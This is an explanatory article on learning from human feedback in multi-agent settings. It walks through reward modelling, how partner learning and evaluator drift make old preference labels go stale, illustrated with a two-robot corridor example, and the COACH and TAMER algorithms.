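# Learning from Human Preferences and Corrections When Other Agents Are Learning Too

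## Learning from feedback, and what changes when several agents learn

Learning from human feedback is a way to train a computer program when nobody can write its goal as a formula. An engineer would struggle to define a good backflip or a polite answer in code, but most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one. The engineer therefore collects these judgements, fits a model that predicts them, and trains the program to produce what the model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, an older method, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to get more reward over time. RLHF uses a reward learned from people instead of one written by hand.

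*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) says that RLHF has become a central framework for fitting language models to human preferences. Most of this work involves a single learner, but many environments have several, such as robots sharing warehouse aisles or cars at a junction. *O-MAPL* (2025), on learning team behaviour from recorded comparisons, calls RLHF for several agents underexplored and argues that extending single-agent methods is not enough, because the agents' policies depend on one another.

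### From two recordings to a trained agent

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system records what happens.
2. The system shows an evaluator two clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long. The evaluator picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they do not compare, in which case the system drops the pair.
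3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score each moment of behaviour so that the clips people preferred add up to the higher totals.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on those scores.

The improved policy then supplies new clips. These steps all run in parallel, so the agent never waits for a human. This makes the method practical, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and the evaluators saw less than 1% of it. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips and land upright each time. On standard simulated robot tasks, the agent did nearly as well with 700 human labels as it did with the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 labels, the agent improved on most of the seven games, but it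 never got past the first level of Qbert.

Step 3 needs an assumption about how a preference relates to a score. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}, \qquad \hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(o_t,a_t)$$

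Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\hat P$ is the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip. At step $t$ of a clip, the agent observes $o_t$ and takes action $a_t$; $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for that step, and $\hat R$ is the total over the clip. The fraction on the right, where $e$ is the constant 2.718…, is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns the difference between the two totals into a probability. Equal totals give 50%, while a lead of 1 for the first clip gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

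The algorithm fits the reward model by adjusting $\hat r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, so the predicted probability of a preference never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in predicted reward.

The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so it gives the same prediction for totals of 3 and 1 as for totals of 103 and 101. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore show differences in reward but never its absolute level. A preference label records that one clip was better than the other, but both may have been very bad.

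Language models are trained in much the same way. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people, then fit a reward model to comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, and finally optimise the language model to score well on the reward model. In the last stage they usually add a penalty for straying far from the imitation-trained model, because without it the language model may learn to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

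### Marks, corrections and interventions

People can give feedback by comparing two options, as a patient does when an optician asks which of two lenses is sharper. They also give feedback in other ways, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sorts these by what the evaluator has to do and what the learner gets from each.

Numerical praise or blame is a score, such as a teacher's seven out of ten or a star rating for a taxi ride. Although a score looks more informative than a comparison, it has no built-in reference point, so the grader has to remember the standard from one case to the next. Christiano's team found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Even when a program supplied perfect feedback on the simulated robot tasks, which ruled out human inconsistency, training on comparisons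 worked much better than training on scores because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

With a correction, the evaluator changes what the agent did. An editor who rewrites a clumsy sentence corrects after the fact. A driving instructor who grabs the wheel corrects during the act, which is called an intervention. The timing affects what the learner can infer. After the edit, both versions exist, so the learner can copy the new one or treat the pair as a comparison that the new one won. After the intervention, nobody knows how the turn would have ended, but the learner can copy the rescue or treat the intervention as evidence that the driving before it was poor. An emergency stop, where the instructor only brakes, gives even less information because it shows no better alternative. Corrections are rich feedback, but the evaluator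 must be able to do at least part of the task, whereas a comparison only requires recognising success.

### Several learners in one environment

The standard mathematical model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, and every agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, usually at the same time as the others. The state and the actions together determine each agent's reward $R_i$ and the probability $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ of each possible next state $s'$. The rewards may be identical, as in a team, directly opposed, as in chess, or something in between.

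Write $\pi_i$ for agent $i$'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. Together they form the joint policy. What agent $i$ can expect to earn, in a form close to that of Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, is

$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_{i,t},a_{-i,t})\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways events could unfold when everyone follows their policy, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The expected return has two arguments, and agent $i$ controls only one of them.

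Suppose two delivery robots repeatedly meet in a narrow corridor. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass and each gets a reward of 1. Otherwise they block each other and get 0. Robot 1 always keeps right, so its expected reward per meeting is the probability that robot 2 also keeps right. Suppose this probability is 0.9 at first, but robot 2 continues learning and ends up keeping left 90% of the time. Robot 1's expected reward falls to 0.1, even though its own policy has not changed.

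The rules of the corridor have not changed either. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, locate the trouble in the way one agent's view of the world absorbs the others. From where agent $i$ stands, the chance of reaching the next state is

$$T_i(s' \mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

that is, the true rule $T$ averaged over whatever the others might do. $T$ stays fixed, but $\pi_{-i}$ sits inside the sum, and whenever the others learn, the average shifts. If the others stop learning, the problem turns back into an ordinary single-agent one, and single-agent methods suffice.

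Game theory has two concepts for describing where such learning might lead. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most when the other agents' policies are fixed. Robot 1's best response is to keep right if robot 2 does so more than half the time, and to keep left if robot 2 keeps right less than half the time. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent is playing a best response, so none gains by changing alone. The corridor has three equilibria, in which both robots keep right, both keep left, or both choose by tossing a fair coin. In the coin-tossing equilibrium the robots block each other half the time, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. When there are several equilibria, the agents also have to settle on the same one.

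Engineers often reduce the problem with centralised training and decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm has access to the full state and everyone's actions; afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes a common version in which the agents share a critic, a network that estimates future reward and is used only in training. Because the critic takes everyone's actions as input, a partner's odd move no longer looks like a change in the environment, and the critic has a steadier target. The target still moves somewhat, because future reward depends on what the partners will do later. The method also needs a training phase separate from use, and the extra information it gives the training algorithm does not update the labels people gave earlier.

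### Three things that can move

Non-stationarity is change over time in the probabilities or rewards a learner faces. In feedback training with several agents, it has three sources: changes in the other agents' policies, in the learner's own policy, and in the evaluator's standards.

When the other agents' policies change, a learner faces what researchers call the moving target problem. The corridor robots may settle on a side, but players in rock-paper-scissors, the example Maisonhaute and colleagues use, can cycle through strategies without settling. If one player always chooses rock, the other's best response is paper. Once the first player adapts to paper, the best response changes again. A single learner in a fixed environment doesn't have this problem.

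A lone agent's own policy still changes as it learns. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that none of the early clips showed, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. When Christiano's team collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, agents did poorly, sometimes in bizarre ways. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. Fresh labels fix this, but they also make the reward model change during training, so even a lone agent is learning in a non-stationary setting, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on feedback given in real time, identifies this simultaneous change in behaviour and feedback target as a source of unstable training.

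Evaluators' standards also change, and the best evidence comes from people judging chatbots. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes that declared both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, an imperfect way to identify a single visitor, and visitors who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change, which is a good reason to prefer comparisons to absolute ratings when feedback has to stay valid over time.

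Raters can be inconsistent over time without becoming stricter. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The second scores were 0.44 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference small enough to be chance. The larger finding was how inconsistent individuals were, with agreement between a person's two ratings at 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect repetition. The team also tuned an idea-generating system to the first round of ratings, but its apparent gains vanished after they corrected for the change in the raters. Ratings may shift partly because people discover their criteria by using them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this, based on a study in which participants revised their criteria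 while grading a language model's outputs.

A lone learner already has to cope with changes in its own policy and in its evaluators. When its partners also learn, their behavior changes too, which makes both of those problems worse. A single agent's policy tends to settle as it nears the best it can do, and the agent stops meeting unfamiliar situations. With learning partners, the best response keeps shifting, so the agent's policy keeps shifting too, and the partners lead it into new situations even when it does nothing new. A change in a partner can also alter what an old label meant.

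The evaluator's task gets harder too. Judging a whole team at once already produces noisy and inconsistent labels, according to Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*. Chen and colleagues interpret their results as showing that people's standards rise with the progress of the whole category, so a model that doesn't change looks worse as its rivals improve. If people judge teams the same way, which is an extrapolation from chatbots, an unchanged agent could be rated lower because its partners got better, or because a partner now gets in its way. Chen's team could separate changes in the judges from changes in the models only because the models in their data were frozen, a condition that doesn't hold when all the agents in a group are still learning.

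## When a partner's learning changes what a judgement means

A judgement about one agent depends on what the agent's partners were doing when the evaluator made it. If the partners later behave differently, the judgement can go out of date, even if the evaluators' standards and the environment's rules stay the same.

### A fixed reward with a moving average

Write $r(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ for the reward when the $n$ agents take these actions in state $s$. This function belongs to the task, like the scoring rules of a sport, and here it never changes. But agent $i$ chooses only $a_i$. What it can expect from that choice is the reward averaged over the others' present policies, just as it experiences the transition rule $T$ only as an average:

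$$\bar r_i^{\,t}(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}^{\,t}(a_{-i}\mid s)\;r(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

The superscript $t$ marks the stage of training. It appears on the others' policies and therefore on the average, but not on $r$. Between an earlier stage $t$ and a later stage $t'$, the average changes by

$$\bar r_i^{\,t'}(s,a_i)-\bar r_i^{\,t}(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\big[\pi_{-i}^{\,t'}(a_{-i}\mid s)-\pi_{-i}^{\,t}(a_{-i}\mid s)\big]\,r(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

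This is zero if the others have not changed, or if their actions make no difference to the reward. Otherwise the average generally moves.

Take the two robots in the corridor again, but let the right-hand side be the quicker one. If both keep left, each gets a reward of 2. If both keep right, each gets 3. If they choose differently, they block each other and get 0. Robot 2 keeps left with probability $q$, so keeping left earns robot 1 an average of $2q$ and keeping right earns it $3(1-q)$. An evaluator compares these two expected returns and answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts:

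$$P(\text{left}\succ\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(5q-3)}}$$

The term $5q-3$ is the difference between the two averages. It is zero at $q=0.6$, where the better choice switches.

| Chance that robot 2 keeps left | Left is worth | Right is worth | Chance that the evaluator prefers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.12 |

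Early in training, when robot 2 keeps left 90% of the time, the evaluator prefers left in 82% of comparisons. Later, robot 2 keeps left 20% of the time, and the evaluator prefers left in 12% of comparisons. The evaluator applies the same standard to the same two actions in both periods.

Suppose an engineer pools equal numbers of labels from the two periods and fits a reward model whose only input is robot 1's action. The share of labels that favour left is 0.47, so the model scores right 0.13 above left. This ranking is wrong for the early period, when a robot trained on it would keep right and earn 0.3 instead of 1.8. The ranking is correct for the later period, but the true gap is 2, about fifteen times as large as the model's. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not correct these errors, because the share favouring left would stay near 0.47.

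The result is similar if the evaluator watches single meetings and never learns the averages. The labels are noisier, because some clips of a good choice show a blocked corridor. The chance that the evaluator prefers a clip of robot 1 keeping left is 0.78 in the early period and 0.19 in the later one, and pooling the two periods gives 0.49.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Their examples include the identity of the person judging and the date of the comparison. They don't discuss learning partners, but the partner's policy, which is missing from this reward model, fits the definition. They prove that a reward model fitted in the usual way, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, ranks the options by Borda count,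 a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. If 55% of the corridor labels come from the early period and 45% from the later one, left wins 50.3% of the comparisons and the model ranks it first. Yet over the same mixture of periods, right earns an average of 1.25 and left earns 1.17, because right wins by a larger margin when it wins.

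As a partial safeguard, the same researchers propose having the model estimate a spread of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. When they tried this on chatbot labels that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without data on which criterion each label followed. In the corridor, a wide spread would warn the engineer that an input was missing, but not that the input was robot 2's policy.

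### Joint and individual judgements

The engineer could ask the evaluator to compare two recordings, one in which both robots keep left and one in which both keep right, instead of asking whether robot 1 should keep left or right. The rewards are 2 and 3 respectively, so the evaluator prefers the second recording with probability 0.73. This probability doesn't depend on $q$ because the recordings already show what robot 2 did, so the evaluator doesn't need to average over its possible actions. A label from the first week of training therefore means the same thing in the tenth.

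This holds only while the evaluator's standard stays fixed. Mu and colleagues' theory of preference learning for teams requires such a condition, that the preference between two given sequences of states and actions must not depend on when the sequences start. The evidence on raters who grow stricter shows that people may not satisfy it.

The evaluator must also judge only what the recording shows. Suppose both robots pass safely but end up facing a junction, and the evaluator marks the clip down because they will probably collide there. That judgement depends on a prediction of what the robots will do next under their present policies. Even a comparison of full joint behaviour can go out of date when those policies change, if the evaluator considers what happens after the clip ends.

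The inputs to the reward model matter as much as the question the evaluator answers. Even if the evaluator watches both robots and judges the pair, the pooling problem returns if the engineer fits a model that takes only robot 1's action as input, because robot 2's action becomes hidden context.

Individual judgements are still useful. Mu and colleagues give each agent its own evaluator to avoid the noisy labels that whole-team judgements produce. In the idealised version of their method, an evaluator compares a recording of the current team with one in which a single agent has a new policy and the others keep theirs. If the evaluator prefers the new version, the agent adopts the policy. The method repeats this for each agent in turn until no evaluator prefers any change, and the researchers prove that the result is a Nash equilibrium. Each judgement is valid only for the partners in the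 recordings, so the method makes new comparisons after every change.

In the corridor, this procedure can stop at the worse of two good outcomes. If both robots start by keeping left, any change by one robot alone lowers the reward, and both evaluators reject it. Both judgements are correct, but the robots keep earning 2 when they could earn 3. The evaluators would see this only if they compared the two joint behaviours.

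### What a model of joint behaviour costs

A reward model that takes both robots' actions as input fixes the problem in this example. It has four rewards to learn: 2 for both left, 3 for both right and 0 for each of the two mismatches. It can train on labels from the early and later periods together, because both reflect the same four rewards. Comparisons determine these rewards only up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the choice between left and right because it raises both averages equally.

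To choose an action, robot 1 multiplies each entry by the current probability of robot 2's action and adds up the results. People supply only the table, which stays fixed, and robot 1 can estimate $q$ from recent meetings without asking anyone. When $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.2, robot 1 can use the same table to find the new answer.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out two difficulties in estimating a partner's policy. The record of past meetings comes from policies that were changing throughout, and the partner may be modelling the first agent at the same time. An average over the last thousand meetings could describe a policy that robot 2 no longer follows.

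Knowing the joint rewards can also add little to coordination. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) compared agents that learn only the value of their own actions with agents that learn the value of every joint action. The simplest game had the same form as the corridor, with a reward of 10 for either of two matching choices and 0 for a mismatch. Over 100 trials both kinds of agent learned to coordinate, and those that learned joint values did only slightly better, because they still had to average those values over their beliefs about the partner before acting. In a larger game, two matching choices earned 10, a safe alternative earned 2, and certain mistakes incurred a penalty. When the penalty was 100, random exploration made the best choices look very bad, and the agents almost always settled on the safe alternative.

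The larger problem is the number of combinations. Two robots with two actions each have four joint actions, and ten such robots have 1,024. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of $N$ agents with ten actions each, which have $10^N$ joint actions. Four such agents have 10,000 joint actions in every state, nearly twice the 5,500 labels that Christiano's team used for an entire Atari game.

The agents also don't try all combinations equally often. If each of two corridor robots independently keeps left 90% of the time, both keep right in 1% of meetings. Among 900 random pairs of clips, about 15 would compare a meeting where both keep left with one where both keep right. That may be enough for two robots. With ten robots, all of them keep right in one meeting out of ten billion, so an evaluator is very unlikely to see it unless somebody stages it. The best joint behaviour may be missing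 from the data because the agents have not learned it yet.

A neural network can fill gaps by generalising from similar combinations, and not every gap matters. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that data on what happens when one agent departs from an equilibrium can be enough to approximate that equilibrium. Engineers can also restrict the form of the reward model, but this may remove the interaction they need. Suppose the model gives each robot a score that depends only on its own action and then adds the two scores. The totals for both-left and both-right must then add up to the same number as the totals for the two mismatches, because both sums contain the same four scores. In the corridor, one sum is 5 and the other is 0, so this model cannot fit however much data it is trained on.

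### Four ways in which old feedback fails

A partner's learning can change the average reward, the best response, the situations that arise, or the apparent cause of a result. Engineers need to tell these apart because the remedies differ.

The average reward can change without changing which action is better. When $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the value of keeping left drops from 1.8 to 1.4, but left is still better than right. A robot that only has to choose a side can keep using the old labels. The size of left's advantage matters once the robot has to weigh it against something else. If keeping left uses extra battery power worth 0.7, the advantage of 1.5 at $q=0.9$ justifies it, but the advantage of only 0.5 at $q=0.7$ does not. A robot using a reward model fitted to the earlier labels would still keep left.

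A much smaller shift in $q$ can change the best response and so reverse the advice. If $q$ moves from 0.65 to 0.55, the value of left falls from 1.30 to 1.10 and the value of right rises from 1.05 to 1.35, making right the better choice. Still choosing left loses only 0.25 per meeting at first, but the loss becomes large if robot 2 continues in the same direction.

Early feedback is especially prone to this reversal because untrained partners behave almost at random. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with three actions. Two agents earn 3 if both choose action A, but incur a penalty of 6 if only one does. Action A looks worse than the alternatives whenever the partner chooses it less than two-fifths of the time. A partner that explores all three actions equally chooses A only one-third of the time, so both agents learn to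 avoid the best action. An evaluator who compared expected returns at that stage would also rate A lower, and the labels would still reflect that rating after the partner had improved.

The opposite problem is that agents that have adapted to each other can behave in ways that work only with the partners they trained with. The 2025 paper *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* found in a case study that agents learning together can settle on brittle conventions, which fail with partners that do not adapt. The same models learned sounder behaviour when the task required them to use what they observed, so the fault lay in the task design rather than the models. In feedback training, a team's high ratings are therefore weak evidence of how well any one member would perform with other partners.

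A partner's learning can lead to situations that few of the old labels cover, even when all of those labels remain true. Suppose robot 1 always keeps left. While robot 2 keeps left in 90% of meetings, the robots block each other in the other 10%. When robot 2 changes to keeping left in only 20%, they block each other in 80%. Robot 1 now spends most meetings working out how to back up and let robot 2 pass, which few of the early clips showed either robot doing. A reward model that takes both robots' actions as input doesn't solve this problem, because people haven't judged enough of this behaviour. The model needs new labels, whereas a changed average may need only a new estimate of $q$.

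The remaining failure is that a reward model can attribute an improvement to the wrong cause. Suppose robot 1 always keeps right while $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Its average reward rises from 0.3 to 2.4, and an evaluator who compares recordings from the two periods will reasonably conclude that the later ones are better. If robot 1 also started flashing its lights between the two periods, a reward model that has no information about robot 2 may learn to reward flashing lights.

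Reward models make such mistakes even under favourable conditions. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained them on 52,326 distinct comparisons and gave them all the information needed to infer the true reward. The models predicted held-out preferences accurately, but they rewarded poor behaviour, scoring it above that of agents trained on the true reward. They had learned to rely on features that merely accompanied good behaviour in the data. If the inputs leave out the partner's actions, they don't even contain the true cause.

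Agents that learn directly from a shared reward can make the same error. *All learning is local* (Chang, Ho and Kaelbling, 2003) describes a simulated grid in which ten agents did not interfere with one another's movements, but each received the sum of everyone's rewards. With a standard learning algorithm, about half of the agents found the best policy early. When the rest found it too, the shared reward rose, and the early learners' performance suddenly collapsed. They had "unlearned" good behaviour because their own actions no longer seemed to explain the reward they received. The best policy had not changed. Their results got worse only because the learning algorithm attributed the change in reward to the wrong agent, which is why methods for dividing credit among team members matter.

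### Why this is more than ordinary distribution shift

All this can be described as distribution shift, in which a model meets data unlike the data it was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on summer traffic may fail in winter, so engineers collect winter data. Retraining that model has no effect on the season, but robot 2 changes partly in response to what robot 1 learned.

Research on performative prediction studies models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route after a concert. Many drivers take that route, it fills up, and the prediction becomes wrong. Retraining on the new traffic may only move the jam. The survey separates two goals that coincide in ordinary machine learning. A model is stable if it is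 the best one for the data its own use produces, so retraining does not change it. A stable model may not be optimal, because optimality requires that no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use produces.

The corridor example has the same gap. When both robots keep left, new labels on robot 1's choice favour left, because going left yields 2 and going right yields 0. Training on these labels keeps robot 1 on the left, so the next batch of labels favours left too. Collecting more recent data, the usual remedy for distribution shift, therefore reinforces the convention that yields 2 and doesn't reveal that another yields 3.

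Fresh labels can also keep the robots from ever settling. Suppose robot 1 keeps left, robot 2 keeps right, and they block each other. One evaluator says robot 1 should keep right, since its partner does. Another says robot 2 should keep left, for the same reason. The engineer trains both robots on this advice at once, so they swap sides and block each other again. The next round of labels makes them switch back. Each label was correct when the evaluator gave it, but training both robots at once made it wrong, so collecting labels faster would not help.

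If only one robot changes at a time, as in the procedure of Mu's team, the cycle ends after one step. Both robots then keep right and earn 3 if robot 1 changes first, or keep left and earn 2 if robot 2 does.

This dependence on past interaction separates a learning partner from a random one. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* sets out formal conditions under which other learners make the environment non-Markovian for an agent that learns on its own, meaning that the current state no longer contains everything needed to predict what comes next. Two meetings in the corridor may look identical to robot 1, but robot 2 may act differently in them because of what happened in earlier meetings.

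With many learners the reactions can become unpredictable. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, analysed several learners that all forecast the same outcome and shift it by acting on their forecasts, as investment funds do when they trade on predicted prices. If the learners adjust slowly enough relative to their combined influence on the outcome, they converge to a state that is both stable and optimal. But at any fixed speed of adjustment, a large enough combined influence can produce mathematical chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different paths. Adding learners raises the combined influence, so a system that settles with a few learners may not settle with more.

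The model uses linear forecasts and no human judgements, so its thresholds don't carry over to feedback training. A single learner with enough influence can also become chaotic in it. Still, the result shows that slow, careful updates by each learner are not always enough, because the maximum safe speed depends on the learners' combined effect on the data.

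## How people's judgements shift as agents improve and as people learn

The evaluators in the corridor examples compared expected returns and kept one standard throughout. People who watch an agent learn also compare each action with what the agent usually does, so they may praise an action early in training and criticize the same action later.

### The same step, praised and punished

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by fixing an agent's behaviour and varying only its history. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted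 route. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of all three behaviours.

Participants rated every step the dog took on a slider from -50 to 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and zero meant doing nothing. Training lasted three episodes. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves, so the feedback had no effect on them. In the first two episodes the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the condition. In the third, the dog took the alright route in all three conditions, and the researchers compared the feedback on its first step.

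| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 | 24.6 | Z = -3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | -10.8 | -18.0 | 20.7 | Z = -2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The table reports Wilcoxon signed-rank tests of whether responses tended to be above or below zero. Responses differed among the conditions in a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares several groups at once (p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann–Whitney tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, the bad condition differed from both the alright and good conditions (p < 0.01 for both), which did not differ significantly from each other.

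Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could explain that. Tiredness does not explain well why people reward a step in one condition and punish it in another. The evidence for the positive response is the weakest of the three because it comes from a one-sided test that is only just significant. The experiment also covers only one step of a simple task, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it usually is.

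### Feedback as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. The advantage is positive when an action is better than the agent's average choice in that state, and negative when it is worse.

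Suppose a clumsy action leads to a return of 1, a passable one to 2 and an excellent one to 3. While the agent almost always takes the clumsy action, $V$ is close to 1, so the passable action has an advantage of about +1 and the excellent one about +2. Once the agent almost always takes the excellent action, $V$ is close to 3, so the excellent action's advantage falls to nearly zero and the passable action's to about -1. An evaluator whose feedback followed the formula would stop praising the excellent action once it became routine, and would punish the passable action they used to reward.

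The researchers regard both patterns as good teaching. Praising less over time saves the trainer effort, and rewarding partial improvements guides the learner before it has found the best action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, extends the idea beyond human feedback by treating any training signal measured against the learner's current competence as closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

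The formula does not fit the dog experiment exactly. When the alright dog takes its usual first step, that step has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave the lowest mean feedback in this condition. They may also have compared the dog with the good behaviour they had seen in the examples, or lost patience with a repeated mistake. The results are stronger evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy than that it follows this formula.

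People could also measure behaviour against the best possible policy. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of preferences based on regret, which for a single action is $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, where the star means that the agent acts optimally from then on. This quantity does not change as the agent improves. In earlier work that the paper cites, regret explained people's comparisons between clips better than the total reward in each clip did. The usual Bradley–Terry reward model relies on that total.

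Their own experiments suggest that designers can partly choose which standard people apply. They tried showing evaluators the relevant quantities, training them to follow a particular model, and rewording the question. Each method moved people's answers significantly towards at least one target model. But the training for one of the models did not carry over when people had to apply it in a new task, possibly because the exercise was too tiring.

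The form of the feedback probably matters too. The dog's trainers gave live scores, which require a remembered standard, and that standard may well have been the agent's recent behaviour. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes comparisons as generally more stable.

### COACH and TAMER

If feedback is already an estimate of the advantage, a learner can use it without a reward model. MacGlashan's team built an algorithm on this idea, called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor chooses actions and the critic calculates how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH puts the human in the critic's place. In its basic form, the update after each piece of feedback is

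$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that define the policy, $\alpha$ is the step size and $f$ is the human's feedback. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. If $f$ equals the advantage on average, the updates follow the slope of expected return and the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. In practice the evaluator cannot see the policy and has to estimate it by watching the agent.

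The team tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action from camera images every 33 milliseconds. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the algorithm applied feedback to the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The only trainer was one of the researchers, so this was more a demonstration than a controlled test.

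An older algorithm, TAMER, trains a model to predict the score a person would give each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted score. This works if the score depends only on the action, but a decline in praise for the same action over time can mislead the model.

MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case where this happened consistently. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large score, and then taught it to approach the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. One reward was much less than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its predicted score for staying until it fell below the score for driving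 forward. With COACH, even weak positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely.

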